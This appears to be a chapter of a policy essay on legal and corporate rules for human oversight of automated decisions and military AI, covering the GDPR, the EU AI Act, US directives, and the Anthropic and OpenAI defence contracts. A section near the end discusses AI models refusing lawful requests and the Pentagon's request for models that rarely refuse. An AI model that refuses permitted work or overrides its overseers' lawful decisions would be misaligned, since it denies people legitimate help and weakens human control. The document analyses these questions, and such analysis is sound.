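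Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament replaced Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Article 22 had banned solely automated decisions, with exceptions for those based on a contract, consent or a special law. Organisations may now make most such decisions without any of these, but they must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Under the new rule, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The change is a loss for people who never wanted a machine to decide, but the safeguards are now much the same whether a bank or a ministry used the machine.

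The Act lets a minister specify by regulation which cases count as having "meaningful" human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but cannot normally amend them, so on this point Parliament has kept only what Montesquieu called the power of rejecting.

Neither version of Article 22 would clearly have helped the Child Benefit claimants. HMRC could have argued that the few checks its staff ran were enough human involvement. A right to human involvement also does not ensure that the person involved has the evidence they need, such as the payroll records.

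### Oversight as a product requirement

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. Article 14 requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, whoever uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

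Article 14 does not require a person to make or approve each decision, except that two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric system, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. That rule has an exception for police and border agencies. Article 14 would therefore fall short of the standard set by Engin and colleagues, who want a person to take part in making the decision. It gives only the agency's staff the power to override the system. Article 86 gives the claimant a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but she must look to the GDPR or national law for an appeal.

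The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that July to delay them. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, including benefits systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

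The Act applies only to AI, and its preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules people have written. HMRC's data matching would probably have fallen outside it even if Britain were still in the EU. Article 22 of the GDPR is broader in this respect because it covers any automated processing, however simple.

### Washington's rules for civil agencies

The United States has no federal statute like either of these. Its civil agencies follow M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office. The memorandum applies to AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. This test is wider than Article 22's "solely" because it also covers systems whose output an official merely signs. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, train the staff who run them and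 keep a person accountable. Where appropriate, they must also offer timely human review and a chance to appeal.

But an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system by finding that meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical work. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office. An appointed official therefore decides whether their own agency may use a system without the safeguards.

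Congress ordered the Office of Management and Budget in 2020 to issue guidance on AI but left most of the content to the executive. In March 2024, the Biden administration told agencies to let people choose a human over AI for some decisions, where practicable. The Trump administration dropped this requirement in its own guidance, M-25-21, a change that needed no vote in Congress. In June 2026, the White House still treated M-25-21 as the standard for civil systems and, in NSPM-11, asked national security agencies to follow similar rules "to the extent appropriate".

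A claimant generally cannot sue an agency for ignoring budget-office guidance. She has better protection under *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments. In 1976 the Court allowed disability benefits to stop before a full hearing, so this protection depends on which benefit she receives.

### A minister with no powers

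In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had begun as a virtual assistant on the government's website. Rama promised that it would make public tenders free of corruption.

Diella, Albania's virtual minister, cannot legally hold office because the constitution allows only people who could be elected to parliament to become ministers. The president's decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and running it, and opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. Diella cannot answer questions in parliament or be dismissed. If it recommended the winner of a tender, a public body would still legally make the award, and a losing bidder would have to challenge that body.

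Albania has therefore not put an AI system in charge of a ministry. The more realistic worry is that a prime minister who controls the system could present his own choices as its findings.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Armed forces have their own wording for human oversight. The US Department of Defense first issued its rule, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

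This does not require a person to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the judgement may consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which can then pick its own targets. It quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term", because the right level differs between weapons and situations. This flexibility is reasonable, since an interceptor and a bomber need different rules, but it also makes it hard for anyone outside the department to show that a given level was too low. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase in the 2023 version without clarifying it.

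Allies use different wording, with three formulations among Australia's coalition partners, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. Britain's formulation, "context-appropriate human involvement", is no more precise.

The directive's definitions are stricter than its main principle. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. An officer who sends a missile to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley is therefore using an autonomous weapon.

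Three senior US officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. Two are civilian under secretaries, and the third is the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is a general or admiral. A substantial change to the algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. These officials approve a type of weapon, and commanders decide when to use it.

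Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Defences against incoming missiles are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive applies only to weapons, so it probably does not cover planning software such as Maven. Even a weapon that ranks targets for its operator counts as semi-autonomous if the operator still chooses among them. The kind of software that helped commanders find a thousand targets in a day is therefore probably not subject to the department's most demanding check.

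The revision that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 was due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, but the department's website still had the 2023 version in early December. Gallego had asked in June whether 90 days was enough time to study the risks, including that American troops could be killed by their own side's weapons. He added that an ally might withdraw US access to its bases or airspace after an accident abroad, which gives an enemy a reason to provoke such an accident.

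### Any lawful use

The directive governs what the military may do with a weapon. The military's AI suppliers also set limits on how their products could be used, and in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out to remove them. In his strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), he ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

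In June, NSPM-11 extended the idea to all national security agencies. They must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although an agency head can grant an exception for up to a year.

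There is a good democratic argument for these terms. Voters can remove a president but not a company's directors, and a supplier that can switch off a system during a war can block the decisions of elected officials. But the argument depends on the law already containing the limits the public wants, because where Congress has not set limits, "any lawful use" means any use the executive chooses.

The same memorandum makes it easier for the executive to set aside its own limits. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to faster deployment, and creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". Directive 3000.09 is a non-statutory requirement, so on a plain reading the board could waive it, though the directive reserves waivers for the Deputy Secretary. Hegseth also wants new models to reach troops within 30 days of their public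 release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Feaver thinks civilians have a right to be wrong about how much danger to accept, but Hegseth made this judgement for the whole department in a memorandum, without a vote.

Neither document gives people outside the government a way to object. NSPM-11 expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. Its ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" only restates existing law. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Suppliers, however, can refuse the contract, as Anthropic did before going to court.

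### What Congress has passed

Congress has mostly given itself a right to be told. Its annual defence acts, according to the Congressional Research Service primer, require the Pentagon to do three things:

- notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and explain it (from the act for 2024);
- report each year until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed (2025);
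- notify Congress of any waiver under the directive (2026).

These reporting duties have some value because a committee that learns of a waiver can hold a hearing or cut funds, but they do not let Congress block a waiver in advance. If the Barrier Removal Board set the directive aside on its own authority, the department might also argue that this was not a waiver "under" the directive, so it had nothing to report. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be.

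The law on surveillance has similar gaps. Constantin (2026) writes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the phrase "all lawful uses" because US law permits domestic mass surveillance. For example, government agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the practice, but the Senate did not. Language models make the gap more serious because they can search and combine such records far faster than analysts can.

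### What Congress may pass

The most ambitious proposal, in the Senate's draft of the defence act for 2027, largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The arms control analyst Xiaodon Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Republican majority on the Armed Services Committee accepted this language in June.

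The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it. Commanders would have to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Operators would need the means to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses.

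These rules would support meaningful human control by giving operators more power and investigators more information, but they contain little about how much time operators must have to act. A weapon could comply even if its operator had only four seconds to use the stop button. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy, so it is a plan for adopting these weapons under supervision rather than restraining their spread. It would leave much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

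Liang finds the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than rival bills from other Democrats. The House committee's version is less detailed overall. It would instruct the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would let the Pentagon decide how to address them.

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had got no further than committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, includes a section on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. Carter (2026), in *What’s in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*, writes that it gives President Trump the defence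 budget he requested, except for a further $350 billion. It was still a bill on 9 December, so the limits in the Senate draft had no legal force.

### Europe's exclusion

The EU's AI Act regulates AI in detail, but Article 2 excludes any system used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. The Act will eventually require a German benefits office to show that its staff can override an AI system, but it does not require this of a German artillery unit. The exclusion was to be expected, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. Constantin points out that a European company that refused a military use of its model would therefore have only its contract to rely on.

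### Nuclear decisions

Governments have agreed more easily on human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The 2022 promise covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the decision itself, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. If software wrongly reported an attack and a president launched in response, a person would still have made the decision. Petrov's scepticism in 1983 mattered earlier in the process, when he had to decide whether to believe the warning. The Senate draft, like the Biden-Xi statement, covers only the decision. It would forbid the use of AI for any decision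 to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but Liang notes that it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

All these promises are political. No court or inspector can enforce them, and a president can withdraw them. Guidance issued with Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 in 2024 prohibited agencies from removing the human from nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance". In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. That statement of policy remains. It is weaker than a prohibition, but only Congress can repeal it.

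### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a convention that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. About 30 governments want a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States does not want one and argues, much as Arkin does, that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians.

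The convention works by consensus, so each country has a veto. Supporters of a treaty hoped that a conference in November 2026 would agree to start formal negotiations, but it did not. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, and names Russia as the country that blocked negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blame both Russia and the United States. CNA also describes a watered-down agreement that leaves open whether any future rules would be binding.

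Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties. A treaty without them might still make autonomous weapons harder to justify in public, but it would not bind two of the countries most able to build them.

The US has preferred a voluntary declaration on responsible military AI, which the State Department issued in 2023. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. The declaration commits them to good practice, but each state judges its own conduct.

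### Who can rewrite the rules

| Rule | Who made it | Who can change it | Appeal for the person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | EU legislature | EU legislature | Yes, though a law that authorises automation sets its own terms |
| AI Act, Article 14 | EU legislature | EU legislature | Only through other laws |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Parliament | Parliament; a minister can define key terms with its approval | Yes |
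| M-25-21 | President's budget office | The same office | Where the agency thinks it appropriate |
| Directive 3000.09 | Department of War | The department or the president | None |
| "Any lawful use" terms | Defence secretary | The secretary or the president | None |
| Duties to notify Congress | Congress | Congress | None |

The military rules unsurprisingly offer no appeal, since the people a weapon may kill cannot contest the decision to use it. Their main protection therefore has to come from rules set in advance and from someone outside the chain of command who can enforce them. In the United States, those rules are the easiest for the executive to change.

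Legislatures can weaken protections too, as the EU did when it postponed Article 14. But the European Commission had to propose the delay publicly, in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states' governments took eight months to approve it. That gave opponents time to object, whereas Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on national security AI in a day.

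## What technology firms say about who should decide

Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" made each AI supplier choose between accepting the government's terms and risking its contracts. Several suppliers have said publicly who they think should have the final say over their products. These statements show the firms' declared positions, but firms also use them to win contracts, recruits and public support, and they are poor evidence of conduct. All the main suppliers say they support democracy, and most would leave military decisions to the government, but they disagree about whether a supplier may ever refuse to help.

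### Palantir and the duty to build

Palantir sells software that lets governments combine and search data from many sources. Besides Maven, its products include Gotham and Foundry, according to DW's *Palantir* (2026). The CIA, the US immigration agency ICE and European security services use Gotham to gather information about people, and the Netherlands and Greece used Foundry to track Covid-19. Police in the German states of Hesse and Bavaria use modified versions of Palantir's products. In 2025, ICE awarded the company $30 million, without competing bids, to build ImmigrationOS, a platform that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

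In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alexander Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs, argue that Silicon Valley grew out of a partnership with the US government that its companies have since forgotten. They write that all the US Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County for a time after the Second World War, but that the best engineers now build shopping sites and photo-sharing apps. They conclude that the "engineering elite" has "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation".

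In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, on the social network X. It describes the technology industry's obligation to help with national defence as a "moral debt". As a second reason to help, it says that America's adversaries will build AI weapons without pausing for "theatrical debates". It also says that if a US Marine asks for a better rifle, engineers should build it, and that the same applies to software. The country can meanwhile continue to debate whether to send the Marine abroad.

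On this view, elected officials decide when to use force and suppliers give them the tools. Karp has made similar arguments for years. In 2019 he wrote in the *Washington Post* that elected representatives and judges should make such decisions, rather than unelected engineers. In a 2020 letter for Palantir's stock market listing, quoted by Quartz, he wrote that engineers may know more than most about software but "do not know more about how society should be organized". He therefore rejects the technocratic claim that experts know best when the question is what goals society should pursue.

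The argument from debt shows that engineers owe their country something, but not that they must build whatever its armed forces request. Even soldiers, who owe far more obedience than contractors, must refuse plainly criminal orders. The argument from rivalry has the same weakness as Rutter's version, because it would justify copying anything an adversary did.

Karp also made a more practical argument at a conference in March 2026, where he predicted that the government would nationalise technology firms' technology if they took away white-collar jobs and also let the military down. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, points out that Karp had a stake in the dispute, because Palantir's platform relies on other companies' models, including Claude. If Anthropic lost its military work, Palantir would have to rebuild part of its product.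 Karp added that he had been "heavily involved" in working out "what can be deployed, where it can be deployed", which suggests that a supplier can influence how the government uses AI even if it never refuses the government.

The book is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 letter. Karp and Zamiska want engineers to help define the "national project", meaning what the country is and what it values. Engineers have as much right as anyone else to join that debate, and joining it is not the same as deciding it. But a company whose software helps to run air strikes and deportations has more influence over the outcome than an individual voter.

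### Another meaning of "republic"

Pettit holds that people are free in a republic because they share control of the state and can contest what it does to them. Karp and Zamiska use "republic" to mean a nation with a common purpose that its government and engineers pursue together. They call for "a union of the state and the software industry". Pettit would ask who controls that union and what someone it harmed could do about it.

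Karp and Zamiska's examples are mostly of leaders and scientists who trusted each other. Thomas Jefferson designed sundials, and James Madison dissected a weasel to test a French theory that American animals were degenerate. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the physicist Hans Bethe went to the White House, and within an hour there was agreement on how to revive the American space programme. NASA opened the next year. Karp and Zamiska tell this as a story about speed, but Congress had to pass a law to create NASA, and it kept control of the agency's budget.

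Karp and Zamiska also base legitimacy on results. They write that the public will forgive a ruling class a great deal if it delivers economic growth and security, and that democratic governments will need more "economic and technical output" to stay legitimate. This is called output legitimacy, and it concerns what people will put up with rather than what they have a right to. Karp and Zamiska cite Habermas for the point that governments risk a crisis of legitimacy when they break their promises to the public. But Habermas thought that relying on results was dangerous because it turned questions about how to live into technical problems. Karp and Zamiska share some of this worry, and complain that Silicon Valley has set aside the question of what makes a good life.

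The political philosopher Alex Priou, who admires the book's patriotism, finds that it has "sparingly little to say" about republicanism or how the people should organise themselves, and much more about how technologists should organise a start-up. He also doubts that early America was a technological republic. The Constitution protects inventors' private rights to their inventions and does not oblige them to work with the state.

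In the most republican of the 22 points, Karp and Zamiska suggest that the United States should consider giving up its purely volunteer army and going to war only if everyone "shares in the risk and the cost". People who might have to fight, or whose children might, have a strong reason to keep control of the decision to go to war. But Karp and Zamiska also predict in the book that drone swarms and robots will dominate the battlefield. If machines do more of the fighting, conscripts will face less risk and this democratic check will weaken.

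### Power without accountability

The political scientist Donald Moynihan, in *Power without accountability*, objects that the 22 points describe a government and technology allies that dominate everyone else and answer to nobody. His main evidence is how Karp and Zamiska write about people who enter public life. They ask for "far more grace" towards them and complain that critics expose their private lives. Moynihan thinks they mean technology executives who go into government. Career civil servants get no such sympathy, he argues, although they swear to uphold the Constitution, must report wrongdoing and are harder to buy than politicians. More than 400,000 employees have left the federal government, many of them forced out.

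Moynihan also argues that Palantir's worldview is inseparable from its business. An AI arms race would earn the company more than AI regulation would, and a government with fewer staff would need more contractors. He thinks a contractor with its own political aims creates a "sovereignty problem", because voters did not choose those aims.

Some of this criticism is unfair. One of the 22 points is that a business which paid its staff as the federal government does "would struggle to survive". Moynihan takes this as a complaint that civil servants are overpaid, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reads it as a call to pay them competitively, which fits the wording better. Palantir's financial motive is a good reason to check its arguments, but it does not refute them, since a company can profit from a true belief.

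His central charge still holds despite these objections. The 22 points discuss what engineers, conscripts, Germany, Japan and a more forgiving public should do, but none mentions a court, an auditor or an appeal, all of which a person would need if ImmigrationOS wrongly identified them as deportable.

Palantir has answered parts of this criticism. Karp told the March conference that "Palantir is the anti-surveillance company" and that technical experts know it. The company has long said that its customers own and control their data, and that its software can restrict access and record who has looked at what. Such records are useful, but mainly to the agency's own managers, who may be the people a claimant or a migrant wants to challenge. Karp has also told *Wired* that Palantir puts principles before profit by refusing to work with China and Russia. Moynihan replies that a firm could hardly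 sell to American security agencies and their main adversaries at once.

Other critics have called the 22 points fascist. The Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde, quoted in Common Dreams, described them as "Technofascism pure!" and as a call for a world dominated by an authoritarian United States and run by "tech-surveillance companies". Karpf (2026) gives more detailed reasons in *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, noting that Karp and Zamiska reject "a vacant and hollow pluralism", rank some cultures above others, and want less scrutiny of elites. Karpf thinks nothing in the text would be out of place in a modern version of Mussolini's regime.

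These similarities are real, since fascists also promised national revival, ranked peoples and brought industry into the service of the state. But fascists also rejected elections and individual rights and glorified violence. Karp and Zamiska declare a "firm and uncontroversial commitment to liberalism", and in one of the 22 points they tell readers to pause, not rejoice, when they defeat an opponent. Priou notes that the book rejects "blood-and-soil" ideas of nationhood. Karpf's comparison is a weak test, because many harmless ideas, such as building better railways, would also have suited Mussolini. The label therefore poorly describes what Karp and Zamiska wrote. A republican can object to the power itself without deciding whether they are fascists, because that power would be dangerous in anyone's hands without outside control.

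The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis makes a different accusation, that Palantir's weapons software deprives Marines of what is left of their ethical judgement. Neither the manifesto nor its critics can settle this claim about how soldiers use Maven.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic also supplies the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive lists intelligence analysis, operational planning, simulation and cyber operations among the uses of Claude, and mentions custom models for national security customers. He accepts that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and adds that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. But he refuses to drop two exceptions, and gives a different kind of reason for each.

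The first is mass domestic surveillance, which he considers incompatible with democratic values. He argues that where it is legal, as when agencies buy Americans' data without a warrant, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

The second exception is fully autonomous weapons. Amodei says they may prove critical to national defence, and he doesn't think they are wrong in principle. But he argues that today's models are not reliable enough and that the safeguards such weapons need do not yet exist. He says Anthropic offered to work with the department to make such weapons more reliable, but the department did not accept.

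These two reasons support different kinds of authority. Anthropic knows better than almost anyone how often Claude makes mistakes, so its warning about weapons is ordinary expert advice. Tests could show that the warning was wrong, and the weapons exception should lapse if models become reliable enough. The surveillance exception would become more important as models improved. It rests on a judgement about what a democracy should permit, and Anthropic has no special expertise on that subject. Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", applies directly to this exception.

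Anthropic can reply that refusing to sell something is not the same as ruling anyone. A printer who refuses to print a government leaflet does not govern the country, because the government can find another printer. This reply is convincing as long as other suppliers can do the work. It is weaker when only a few companies make the most capable models, and weaker still if they all refuse the same things.

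Amodei also wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not held up the military's use of its models. If so, the department was objecting to a power that Anthropic had barely used. That is a republican objection, since Pettit likewise objects to what a kind master could do. Anthropic's objection to mass domestic surveillance has the same form, because the department told OpenAI that it had no plans to conduct any. Each side wanted a guarantee against a power that the other promised not to abuse, and the dispute ended in a blacklisting and a lawsuit.

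### OpenAI's red lines and its contract

OpenAI signed a contract for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day after Amodei's statement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) claims that the contract has stronger safeguards than any earlier agreement of this kind, including Anthropic's. It announces three "red lines", but the contract also lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". After widespread criticism, the two sides added wording on surveillance on 2 March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

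OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract. They are narrower than the red lines:

| Stated red line | Published contract wording | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data (March version) | Data on Americans gathered while watching foreigners; what counts as surveillance |
| No directing autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law or department policy requires human control | Weapons for which no rule requires it |
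| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over decisions that need human approval under the same rules | Decisions for which no rule requires approval |

The last two limits add little to existing rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so a ban that applies only where policy requires human control may prohibit very little.

The March wording on surveillance is an improvement because it expressly covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", the gap in the law that worried Amodei. OpenAI also says the department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use the system.

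Critics doubt that these words will bind the government. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official calls the word "intentionally" a "get out of jail free card". The article cites James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, who told the Senate in 2013 that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden soon showed that it did so routinely. The government considers it lawful to collect Americans' messages while monitoring foreigners. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would count compiling files on private citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance". Carson is not a neutral witness, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the text does not define the word.

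OpenAI's replies rely less on the contract than on its own technical control:

- **Cloud only.** The model runs on remote servers and not on the weapons themselves, which OpenAI says rules out fully autonomous weapons.
- **A "safety stack".** OpenAI runs the filters that check how people use the model, and can update them.
- **Staff.** OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part in the work.
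- **Fixed standards.** OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it.
- **Termination.** OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke it.

The first reply is only partly convincing. A weapon that must work when an enemy jams its signals needs onboard software, but a model in a distant data centre could still choose targets for a drone that stayed connected. The fourth has some support, because the text cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. But that version already lets the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review of new weapons, so holding to it also preserves the waiver. The safety stack and the engineers could do more than any clause, because they might notice a forbidden use as it happened. They also give OpenAI considerable practical power over a military system, which is what Hegseth objected to in Anthropic's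 case.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clear up the doubts only by releasing the contract. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, told a questioner on X that she was not obliged to share its wording. She also wrote that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercially available data at scale. But a declassified 2022 intelligence report shows that the department was among the agencies collecting such data. If Mulligan misunderstood what the law allows, "all lawful purposes" may permit more than OpenAI thought it had agreed to.

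Altman reportedly told staff in early March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract. OpenAI therefore gives the state the final say over operations but keeps control of the filters and the right to withdraw.

### When the model refuses

A company can also build refusals into the model. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to refuse to help anyone seize or keep power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Such plans have always needed the cooperation of many people, and Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse, much as soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. The constitution forbids only a few things absolutely, and one of them is helping with the most extreme and flagrant seizures of power.

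For less obvious cases, Claude's constitution tells Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power through a process widely recognised as fair, or through fraud, coercion or evasion of constitutional limits. Claude should also consider whether that person will still answer to elections, courts and a free press, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution warns that existing laws may fail to prevent dangerous concentrations of power, or may change for the worse. Claude may therefore refuse lawful requests, and an "any lawful use" contract is meant to prevent such refusals.

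In each conversation, Claude judges legitimacy by criteria that Anthropic wrote and has final authority over. Under the constitution, Claude may object openly and decline to take part, but should not deceive its legitimate overseers, sabotage their work or resist retraining. This limit is sensible because Claude's judgement may be faulty, but it also means that Claude's refusal protects the public against Anthropic only as long as Anthropic leaves it in place.

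The check can also fail because a model often has access to only a small part of a plan. A request to list the home addresses of two hundred officials could come from a postal service or from people preparing a coup, and a careful plotter would divide the work into harmless-looking requests. A deception that works on one copy of a model could work on every copy, whereas some soldiers may refuse an order that others obey. A model that refuses too readily could obstruct an elected government that is acting lawfully, and voters could not remove it.

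The constitution also covers only general-use Claude models. Anthropic says it trains some specialised models that do not fully fit the document, and Amodei's statement mentions custom models for national security. It is therefore unclear whether the models with the most opportunity to help in an unlawful seizure of power would refuse.

Military customers have an understandable reason to want fewer refusals, since the consumer version of ChatGPT will not help an officer whose job is to rank targets for drone strikes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a document, obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, that describes OpenAI "Mission Models" that would "have minimal refusal rates". The document doesn't specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now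 at the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards".

OpenAI says that it rejected this language, that the department agreed to remove it, and that the final contract does not contain it. The department says the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company. There is some reason to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said the document was not final. Another document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the amended contract of that number. The 27 February version has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. The records are good evidence that the department asked for such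 models, but they do not show that OpenAI agreed to supply them.

A rule that a model should rarely refuse would not distinguish between refusals. An army could reasonably ask for a model that discusses air strikes and still accept one that refuses to help it suppress an election. For that, someone would have to specify which refusals must stay and stop the customer from removing them. A law could do this more securely than a company's training document, because neither the supplier nor the department could change it alone.

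### The other suppliers and the contracts

Google has moved furthest from its original position. In 2018, after staff protests, it declined to renew its work on Project Maven, which Palantir took over. It also promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika justified the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. They promised "appropriate human oversight" but did not say who would decide what was appropriate.

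In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced Grok for Government, a set of products that included custom models for national security. xAI presented them as a service to the state and offered no theory of who should control their use. Anduril, which makes autonomous aircraft and software for coordinating them, has argued more about machines than about companies. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, says there is no moral high ground in a land mine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank. This is Arkin's argument that weapons spare civilians when they are better at distinguishing targets, and it does not settle who should choose the target. In 2018 Luckey and a co-founder, Trae Stephens, urged Silicon Valley to stop ostracising the military.

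In July 2025 the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records from these deals, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four contracts provide for the company and the department to exchange information. A February amendment to OpenAI's contract also allows its engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations.

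The records show a closer relationship than the companies' public statements suggest. A supplier that helps to develop a system inside a military command does more than sell it with a list of forbidden uses. Working this closely may let its staff notice misuse early, but it may also make them reluctant to report it, because they share the command's goals and their employer wants the next contract.

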